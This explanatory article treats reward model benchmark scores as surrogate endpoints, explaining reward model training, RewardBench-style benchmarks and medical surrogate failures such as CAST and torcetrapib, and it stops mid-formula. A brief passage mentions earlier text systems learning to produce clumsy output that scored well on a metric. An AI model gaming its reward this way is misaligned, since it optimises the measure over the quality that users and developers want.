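# Reward model benchmark scores as surrogate endpoints for the behaviour of trained policies

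## What is a reward model, and what does its benchmark score measure?

A reward model takes a prompt, such as a user's question, and one possible answer, and returns a single number that scores the answer. Developers train it to reflect human preferences or correctness, so a better answer should get a higher score. They use the reward model to improve a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text, either by training the language model further to produce higher-scoring answers or by using the scores to choose among its answers. Researchers call this language model the policy.

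Many reward models are freely available, and developers usually compare them by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers already marked as better or worse. But developers want to know about downstream performance, which is the quality of the policy after training or selection, as judged by people or by tests other than the reward model.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the idea of training a system on scores for its text to work on translation and summarisation in the 2010s, when researchers rewarded systems for the words their text shared with a human-written reference. The systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for games and robotics, learning the reward from people's judgements, and by 2020 other researchers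 had applied the method to summaries. A reward model does much the same job as a metric for grading generated text, as Gehrmann points out, but its scores also steer training.

### From preference pairs to scores

The usual data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a judgment of which answer is better. The better answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". A person, an automatic check or another language model can make the judgment. Pairs are popular because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score answers on a consistent scale.

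To turn verdicts into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 3.2 means little by itself.

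Training then adjusts the reward model so that the verdicts in the data become as probable as possible. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the average over all pairs of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the sum when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and 2.13 when the chosen answer scores two points lower.

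### Three ways to use the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. If four answers score 1.2, 0.3, 2.6 and −0.4, the user sees the third. The policy does not change, but every question requires generating N answers.

Policy-gradient training does change the policy. It is reinforcement learning that repeatedly updates the policy to raise its reward: the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes high-scoring answers more likely. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are versions of it. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from the answers on which the reward model learned. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the result as a reward model that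 has to extrapolate where it used to interpolate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. To compute it, one takes answers from the trained policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero if nothing has moved. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving, and Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main PPO runs. Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of answers, though by a bounded amount: with N = 16 the KL divergence is at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8.

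The third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss again, but replaces the reward model's score with a quantity computed from the policy itself:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

No separate reward model runs during DPO training, though a developer may use one beforehand to score several sampled answers and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. DPO is stable and takes little compute, but Pan and colleagues note that the pairs stay the same while the policy changes. The DPO formula also allows any policy trained with it to serve as a reward model.

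### Pairwise accuracy, worked by hand

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Take four invented pairs:

| Pair | Score of better answer | Score of worse answer | Difference | Difference after dividing all scores by 10 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 | +0.17 | yes |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.02 | yes |
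| C | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +0.10 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.06 | no |

Three of the four differences are positive, so the accuracy is 75%. The narrow success on pair B counts as much as the clear one on pair A.

Dividing or multiplying every score by ten leaves the sign of each difference unchanged, so the accuracy stays at 75%. The average Bradley–Terry loss rises from 0.53 to 0.67 after the division, close to the 0.69 of a model that rates all answers equal. It rises to 1.53 after the multiplication, because the difference on pair D, which has the wrong sign, is now ten times as large.

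Multiplying every reward by ten changes neither the reward model's accuracy nor the answer that best-of-N picks, because the answers keep the same order. In policy-gradient training with $\beta$ held fixed, however, it has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as cutting the penalty to a tenth. Some algorithms remove this effect by normalising rewards first, as GRPO commonly does within each group of answers to a prompt.

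### The main benchmark formats

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released the first widely used reward model benchmark, *RewardBench*, in 2024. It is scored as described above and has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, so random guessing gets about half right. The prompts fall into four categories called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many of the rejected answers have a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. At launch, three of the top five entries were policies trained with DPO.

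RewardBench 2, from a team led by the same institute, is harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must rate the correct one above all three, so random guessing would score 25%. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would score about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if the three comparisons were independent. The real figure would usually be somewhat higher because the comparisons share the correct answer. Malik and colleagues found that leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original benchmark. They took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots so that the benchmark would not overlap with the tests that developers later run on the policy.

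The final RewardBench 2 score is a plain average over six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Because the domains differ in size, each of the 160 instruction-following prompts counts about three times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts. Questions in the Ties domain, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers, and part of the score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This part therefore measures the relative size of reward differences as well as the order of the answers, but it can't detect a uniform rescaling of the rewards, which changes the gap and the spread in proportion.

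A group at Berkeley took a different approach to deciding which answer is better. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in two halves:

- The human preference half has 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Accuracy is the share of votes with which the reward model agrees, leaving out those where the user declared a tie.
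- The correctness half has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from one language model, and an automatic check labels every answer right or wrong. For pairwise accuracy, the team drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.

PPE has 32 answers per prompt, so it can also simulate best-of-N directly. Frick and colleagues plot how often the top-scoring answer is correct as the number of candidates rises from 1 to 32. They say that choosing among 32 answers produces about as much KL divergence as PPO training.

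Newer benchmarks have mostly kept to accuracy. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which covers legal questions, uses pairwise accuracy as its main measure. For reward models that compare two answers side by side, it runs each pair in both orders, because order alone can change which answer the model prefers.

### Reward models in 2026

Some tasks no longer need a learned reward model. A program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical result with the known answer, and developers train directly on the results of these checks. General conversation, writing and advice have no such check. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) concludes that training for these tasks still depends on learned reward models.

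Classic learned reward models output only a number. Newer generative reward models are language models that write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the accuracy of a generative reward model as the agreement between its verdict and the label, so its result goes into the same tables as those of classic models. Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, with only a prompt.

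A verdict of "the first is better" is awkward as a training signal because it doesn't give either answer its own score. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, instead use a judge that grades each answer alone against a list of criteria derived from the prompt. The judge can run a short program to check things like word limits. Each hard requirement that the answer meets adds one point, and softer qualities together add less than one, so good style can't make up for a missed requirement. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trains a judge to output both a ranking of two answers and a helpfulness score for each.

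These newer systems have only just passed the classic kind on RewardBench 2. The highest full score in the tables of *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) is 86.0%, for a judge with a written evaluation procedure, tools and extra evidence on individual prompts. Without the extra evidence it scores 85.0%, and the same language model as a plain judge scores 81.1%. The best classic model, a fairly small one that already led the table in 2025, averages 84.1%, with scores ranging from 66.3% on precise instruction following to 98.4% on focus.

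Scores on the original RewardBench are already close to the maximum. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, reached 93.75% on the prompts they had not used for development. PPE looks harder. The best results listed by Wang and colleagues (September 2026) are 70.6% on human votes and 75.1% on correctness, though their table leaves out the classic model that leads on RewardBench 2. People often disagree, which may limit how high scores on human votes can go. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on one well-known preference dataset.

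### Why developers want a substitute for training

The direct way to compare two reward models is to train a policy against each and see which policy is better. Frick and colleagues at Berkeley call this the gold standard but say it is prohibitively expensive. Each reward model needs its own training run, often several to find good settings, and then someone has to evaluate the policies. For their own validation, Frick and colleagues put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena and waited for people to vote. By comparison, running RewardBench 2 only requires the reward model to score several thousand ready-made answers once.

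Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N, where all of them could rank the same stored answers, but only 17 with PPO, which needs a separate training run for each reward model. Both teams report correlations between benchmark scores and downstream results, but these vary widely in strength. Developers already use accuracy to decide whether a reward model is good enough to train with. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, gives about 90% as the common threshold.

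In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure used in place of the outcome that matters in itself, such as a patient's survival, because the surrogate is quicker or cheaper to obtain. The outcome it stands in for is called the final outcome. For reward models, the benchmark score is the surrogate and downstream performance is the final outcome. A developer who picks the higher-scoring reward model is assuming that it will lead to the better policy.

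## How have surrogate endpoints misled medicine?

Doctors have often made a similar assumption about drugs, that a treatment which improves a laboratory measurement will also help patients live longer or feel better. In four well-known cases, the assumption proved wrong or remained unproven after large trials. The antiarrhythmic drugs of the 1980s were already on sale for one group of patients when doctors began giving them to many others. Torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, never reached the market. Regulators approved rosiglitazone, for diabetes, and aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease, based on surrogate endpoints.

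### Antiarrhythmic drugs and the CAST trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that patients with these arrhythmias have an almost fourfold higher risk of dying from heart complications. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. Nobody had shown that the drugs reduced deaths, but more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

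Experts agreed less than it seemed about judging heart drugs by whether they suppressed extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the FDA and the drug companies organised to decide whether approval trials had to count deaths or only extra beats. In Holman's account, the cardiologist in charge had company support and blocked critical discussion, and the panel decided that counting extra beats was enough. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats bring on sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed.

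The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, counted deaths among patients who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. Investigators gave them encainide, flecainide or a placebo, and stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one additional death for every 22 patients treated. The final totals were 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo, of which 43 and 16 were sudden. Later results also showed a higher risk of death with a third drug, moricizine.

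Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe a likely mechanism. Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels in heart cells, which slows the electrical signal through the muscle. Normally the signal dies out after each beat because the tissue it has just passed through hasn't recovered enough to respond again. A slower signal gives the tissue more time to recover, so the signal can travel in a loop and keep re-exciting the heart. The drugs could therefore suppress the harmless-looking extra beats and still make a fatal rhythm more likely. Poor blood supply and a build-up of the drug in the body may have contributed.

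The same problem occurred with d-sotalol, which blocks a potassium channel rather than a sodium channel. In a similar trial called SWORD, doctors gave the drug to heart attack survivors. The investigators stopped the trial early because 5.0% of the patients on d-sotalol had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle. People with more cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles tend to have less heart disease, while cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles raises the risk. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL.

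Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) ran the ILLUMINATE trial to find out whether this helped patients, and reported the results in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*. They gave 15,067 high-risk patients either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and their LDL had fallen by 24.9%.

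The trial was meant to last four and a half years but ended after a median of 550 days because the torcetrapib patients were doing worse. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) lists major cardiovascular events in 6.2% of the 7,533 patients given torcetrapib and 5.0% of the 7,534 patients not given it. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reports 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without it. The manufacturer ended the drug's development in December 2006, before any regulator had approved it.

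One possible cause of the deaths was blood pressure, which rose by 5.4 mm Hg on torcetrapib. Aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, also rose. But among patients whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg, 0.9% died, compared with 1.5% of the rest. This is weak evidence, because the investigators made the comparison afterwards and had not randomly assigned patients to the two groups. Barter and colleagues called the mechanism unknown and could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

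Three more drugs that block CETP reached large trials, and Armitage and colleagues review them all:

| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Cardiovascular events, drug v control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | up 72% | down 25% | 6.2% v 5.0% |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | up about 25% | no change | 8.3% v 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | up 132% | down 37% as measured, probably nearer 19% | 12.9% v 12.8% |
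| Anacetrapib | about 30,000 | doubled | modest fall | 9% fewer with the drug |

Evacetrapib greatly raised HDL cholesterol, which should have prevented many heart attacks if HDL cholesterol protected the heart, but the drug did not reduce them. Of the CETP inhibitors, the class of drugs it belongs to, only anacetrapib reduced cardiovascular events in a large trial, and the fall in LDL and similar particles could account for the size of that benefit without any effect from HDL. Anacetrapib's maker did not seek approval, partly because the drug builds up in body fat.

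Genetic studies support the same conclusion. People who inherit variants that raise only HDL cholesterol do not have less heart disease, according to Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021) in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. Their affiliations include the developer of a newer CETP drug designed to lower LDL, which gives them an interest in this interpretation, but Armitage and colleagues interpret the genetics in much the same way.

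Raising HDL cholesterol therefore seems to have done no good, and some other effect of torcetrapib seems to have done enough harm to outweigh any benefit from lower LDL cholesterol. A measurement closer to the disease was less encouraging than the cholesterol levels. In two trials that ran alongside ILLUMINATE, ultrasound scans showed no overall improvement in the thickness of patients' neck arteries, but the results came out only after ILLUMINATE had closed.

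### Rosiglitazone and aducanumab

Diabetes drugs usually win approval by lowering blood glucose or HbA1c, a blood marker that reflects average glucose over the previous few months. The FDA approved rosiglitazone on this basis in 1999 after short trials, and its European counterpart followed in 2000. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, describe evidence that emerged about ten years later from pooled analyses of many trials and from RECORD, a trial that followed 4,447 patients for six years and counted cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. Adding rosiglitazone to standard treatment did not reduce cardiovascular risk. More patients went into hospital with heart failure, and there may have been more heart attacks.

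Rosiglitazone lowered blood glucose, as the early trials had shown, but it also affected the heart in ways that a glucose test can't detect. It left the European market in 2010. HbA1c remains an accepted surrogate for diabetes drugs, though *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* lists it among the surrogates whose link to disease is in considerable doubt.

Aducanumab is a more contested case. It reduces amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Two of its trials stopped early because patients seemed unlikely to benefit. The FDA approved it anyway in 2021, because amyloid had fallen in one of the trials. *A call for better reporting of trials using surrogate primary endpoints* (Manyara, Ciani and Taylor, 2022) reports that three members of an FDA committee resigned over the decision. Medicare, the federal health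 plan for older Americans, agreed to pay for the drug only for patients in trials. The published report on the two trials didn't contain the word "surrogate".

Both trials stopped early, so they left the question of benefit more open than CAST or ILLUMINATE did, and the surrogate was unproven rather than refuted. Manyara and colleagues suggest that Alzheimer's may also damage the brain by routes that don't involve amyloid, so removing amyloid might achieve little.

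The FDA gave lecanemab, another drug that reduces amyloid, accelerated approval in 2023 on the basis of that reduction, and full approval once confirmatory data arrived (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025, *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*). Its success doesn't justify the earlier decision on aducanumab, because two drugs can lower the same protein and still affect patients differently.

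### Why a surrogate and the final outcome part ways

Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A measurement can predict which patients will die and still fail to predict how a drug will affect them. Fleming and DeMets give four causal explanations for this failure, and more than one can apply to the same drug.

A surrogate may correlate with the patient's outcome without affecting it, because the disease changes both. Changing the surrogate then does nothing for the patient. HDL cholesterol now looks like an example.

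A disease may also harm patients by several paths, with the surrogate on only one of them. A drug that acts on that path can greatly improve the surrogate but leave most of the damage untouched. Manyara and colleagues propose this explanation for amyloid.

A surrogate can also hide a treatment's benefit, if the treatment works in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get dangerous infections because their white blood cells swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers expected the drug interferon gamma to restore the cells' ability to kill bacteria, and at first planned a placebo-controlled trial just long enough to measure this in the laboratory. Before the trial began, they redesigned it so that they could count infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory tests, so the original trial would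 have led them to discard an effective treatment.

Finally, the drug may do something unintended that has nothing to do with the disease process. Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation, though they admit they are speculating, since even in hindsight nobody fully understands how these drugs act. They cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of older cholesterol treatments. On average, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%.

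A treatment's unintended effects can change how a surrogate relates to the outcome, as happened with sodium fluoride and bone density. Dense bones usually break less easily, and fluoride makes bones denser. In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, it raised the density of the lower spine by 35%. But the treated women had 163 new spinal fractures and 72 other fractures, compared with 136 and 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones brittle. The treatment had produced a different kind of bone, whose density was not a reliable guide to its strength.

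Even a surrogate on the only causal path can mislead if the treatment's effect on it is too small or too brief. In advanced bowel cancer, adding leucovorin to the standard drug fluorouracil roughly doubled the share of patients whose tumours shrank substantially, from 11% to 23%, but survival hardly changed across almost 1,400 patients. Fleming and DeMets point out that few of the tumours disappeared completely and that shrinkage doesn't always last, though the treatment's toxicity may also have contributed.

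### Surrogates that worked, and the cost of waiting

Blood pressure is the standard example of a good surrogate. Patients feel no immediate benefit from lowering it, but large trials have shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that companies with a new blood pressure drug therefore need only show that it lowers blood pressure.

Fleming and DeMets accepted the evidence for low-dose diuretics, an old and cheap class of drug. They were less sure about newer classes that cost up to 30 times as much, because by 1996 no completed randomised trial had tested whether these drugs prevented cardiovascular disease or deaths in patients with high blood pressure and no earlier heart disease. Ellenberg had made the general point three years earlier that a surrogate suited to one class of treatment may not suit another that works by a different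 mechanism.

Research on HIV produced both a bad surrogate and a good one. The bad one, popular in the early 1990s, was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In a review of 16 large trials described by Fleming and DeMets, CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. Predicting a benefit whenever the count improved would therefore have been right in seven trials out of 13, little better than chance.

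Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has been a much better surrogate endpoint than the CD4 count. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets worried that the new protease inhibitors reduced it strongly but only briefly. Ayupova and colleagues now cite lower viral load as a reliable predictor of slower disease and a lower risk of AIDS. One plausible reason is that viral load measures the virus that causes the disease, whereas the CD4 count measures some of the damage.

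The evidence for LDL cholesterol as a surrogate was also poor at first but later improved. Shortly before the 1996 critique, a Scandinavian trial found that simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths from all causes by 30%. Later trials and genetic studies confirmed that LDL particles cause heart disease and that reducing them lowers the risk.

Insisting on final outcomes also has drawbacks. Ellenberg notes that survival trials in some cancers need many years and very large numbers of patients, and that people who are ill now may miss a better treatment while the trials run. Differences in survival between the groups can also be hard to interpret, because patients may die of something else or switch to other treatments when the first one fails.

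A trial testing whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer could have required more than 50,000 men if it had counted deaths or symptomatic cancers. Counting cancers found by biopsy instead cut that number to about a third. But about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer too small to notice, and fewer than 3% develop a fatal one. Fleming and DeMets therefore warned that finasteride might reduce positive biopsies without preventing any illness or death.

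They recommended surrogates for smaller, earlier trials, where researchers decide which treatments deserve a full test. They wanted definitive trials to measure final outcomes unless someone had already rigorously validated the surrogate. The FDA's accelerated approval programme takes more risk by letting a drug for a serious condition onto the market if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then confirm the benefit.

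### How large is the problem overall?

The famous failures could be unrepresentative. Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes*, say that complete failures of surrogates are relatively rare. To look for a more general bias, they took trials published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006 and compared 84 whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 in similar areas of medicine that measured final outcomes.

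Their main analysis used the 134 trials in which each patient either had or didn't have the outcome in question. For each trial, an odds ratio compared the odds of a bad result with and without the treatment, so 1 means no difference and lower values mean more benefit. The average was 0.51 in trials that measured a surrogate and 0.76 in trials that measured a final outcome, which means treatment cut the odds of a bad result by about half in the first group and about a quarter in the second. After adjustment for differences between the trials, the odds ratio for final outcomes was 1.46 times the one for surrogates (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). Surrogate trials were also more likely to report a positive result (62% against 37%).

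This is the source of the common claim that surrogate trials overstate benefits by more than 40%, but the evidence for it is weaker than the figure suggests. The surrogate trials were smaller and more often took place at a single hospital, and such trials tend to report larger effects whatever their endpoint. When Ciani, Buyse and colleagues also adjusted for single-hospital trials, the ratio fell to 1.28, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.72, which includes 1 (no difference).

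The two groups of trials also tested different treatments. A drug may really have a larger effect on a blood test than on survival, and a trial can measure the blood test correctly. The benefit is overstated when someone reads the effect on the blood test as the effect on survival. Comparing the same drug on both kinds of outcome would be better, but such data are scarce. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* looked at drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates and found larger effects in the approval trials than in later trials with patient-relevant outcomes, but there were only three of the later trials.

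Cancer drug approvals rely on surrogates more heavily than most. In *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020) counted 194 approvals, for 132 drugs, that the FDA granted on the basis of a surrogate between January 1992 and July 2019. The surrogate was the share of patients whose tumours shrank in 127 approvals, and progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, in the other 67. The FDA granted 70 of the 194 approvals in the last four years of the period.

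In 64 cases the FDA was accepting the surrogate for that type of cancer for the first time. Chen, Haslam and Prasad looked for earlier studies of how well the surrogate correlated with overall survival. They found a high correlation (0.85 or more) in three cases, a medium one in one case and a poor one (0.7 or less) in ten. The studies disagreed in 11 cases, and there was no documented correlation in the remaining 39. A surrogate that hasn't been studied this way may still be good, but the regulator has no evidence that it is. For 113 of the 194 approvals, they also found no report after approval of how the drug affected survival or patients' own accounts of their health.

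## How does medicine test a surrogate?

A surrogate can track the final outcome closely and still mislead doctors about a treatment, as the antiarrhythmic drugs showed. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal test of whether a surrogate could be trusted. Later statisticians found faults in it and proposed replacements. The usual test today is to compare treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the final outcome across many trials.

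### Prentice's definition and criteria

Prentice wanted a surrogate to give the same answer as the final outcome to the question of whether a treatment does anything. Let $S$ be the surrogate, $T$ the final outcome and $Z$ the treatment, with $Z = 1$ for patients who receive it and $Z = 0$ for those who don't. By his definition, $S$ is a valid surrogate for $T$ if

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

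where $f$ is a probability distribution. In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the final outcome unchanged.

Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, as Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, point out, and chance would make some of them disagree. Prentice therefore offered four criteria that researchers can check within one trial:

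1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the final outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the final outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the final outcome: $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$.

The fourth criterion contains the main idea, which is that the whole effect of the treatment shows up in the surrogate.

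In practice the criteria are hard to meet. Researchers usually want a surrogate because they lack clear evidence about the final outcome, but the second criterion requires that evidence. Buyse and Molenberghs's team tried the criteria on two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer, which tested adding a third drug to a standard pair. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the final outcome was survival. The third drug had a significant effect on the surrogate (p = 0.013), but its effect on survival narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), so the surrogate failed the second criterion.

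The fourth criterion has the opposite weakness, because a trial can seem to meet it just by being small. If no significant treatment effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate, there may be no remaining effect, or the trial may have too few patients to detect one.

### The proportion explained

In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of testing whether it accounts for everything. Let $\beta$ be the effect of treatment on the final outcome, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

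$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If a drug adds four months of life, and one month of that benefit remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the surrogate explains 75% of the benefit. For a good surrogate, this proportion would be close to 1, with a confidence interval well above some minimum such as 0.5 or 0.75.

The proportion explained can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true proportion. In the ovarian cancer trials $\beta$ was 0.149 and $\beta_S$ was −0.051, so the estimate was 134%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 195%. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, with sight at six months as the surrogate for sight at one year, the estimate was 61% and the interval ran from −19% to 141%, which is too wide to be useful.

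The problem is that the measure divides by $\beta$, which is often small and uncertain. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) adds that the measure loses its meaning if the surrogate and the final outcome are related differently in treated and untreated patients.

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed two replacements in 1998. The relative effect, $\beta / \alpha$, is the effect of treatment on the final outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is the correlation between surrogate and final outcome after allowing for treatment. In the ovarian cancer trials these were 0.65 and 0.94. To predict a new drug's effect on survival, one would multiply its effect on the surrogate by 0.65. But that assumes the ratio is the same for every treatment, which a single ratio can't show.

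### A perfect correlation with the wrong sign

An invented trial shows how badly this assumption can fail. Higher values are better for both the surrogate and the final outcome. Within each arm, the final outcome rises by 1 for every rise of 1 in the surrogate. The treatment raises the surrogate by 2, but it also harms patients in a way the surrogate doesn't measure, which makes the final outcome 5 lower at every value of the surrogate.

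| Arm | Surrogate, three patients | Final outcome, same patients |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 8, 10, 12 (mean 10) | 8, 10, 12 (mean 10) |
| Treatment | 10, 12, 14 (mean 12) | 5, 7, 9 (mean 7) |

The surrogate and the final outcome are perfectly correlated within each arm, so a doctor who knew the surrogate could say exactly which patients in an arm would do best. But the treatment raises the surrogate by 2 and lowers the final outcome by 3. A doctor relying on the correlation might have expected the final outcome to rise by 2 as well.

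The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives antiarrhythmic drugs as a notable example.

Prentice's definition doesn't rule out this treatment, because the treatment changes both measures and the definition ignores direction. His fourth criterion does detect the problem, because at a surrogate value of 10, an untreated patient has an outcome of 10 and a treated patient has one of 5. The proportion explained is 1 − (−5)/(−3), or −67%, and the relative effect is −1.5. The adjusted association, however, is a perfect 1. All the measures that detect the problem require the final outcomes of treated patients, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary.

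*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the danger beforehand. Could the treatment harm patients directly, without acting through the surrogate? Could something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome? Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

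The last possibility is the least obvious. Suppose that in half of patients a drug raises the surrogate by 3, but the surrogate has no effect on their health. In the other half, the drug lowers the surrogate by 1, and their health falls by 1 as a result. On average, the surrogate rises by 1 and health falls by 0.5. Answering "probably not" to all three questions is reassuring, but the answers remain a matter of judgement.

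### Two levels of association

Buyse and Molenberghs's team extended their two measures in 2000 to data from many trials. The individual-level association shows how closely surrogate and final outcome agree from one patient to the next, after removing differences between trials and between treatments:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{TT}}$$

Here $\sigma_{SS}$ and $\sigma_{TT}$ are the remaining variances of the surrogate and the final outcome, and $\sigma_{ST}$ is their covariance. The formula gives the ordinary squared correlation, which researchers can estimate from one trial with enough patients.

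The trial-level association shows how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome. Each trial $i$ contributes one pair of effects, $\alpha_i$ on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ on the final outcome. In its simpler form, the trial-level R-squared is

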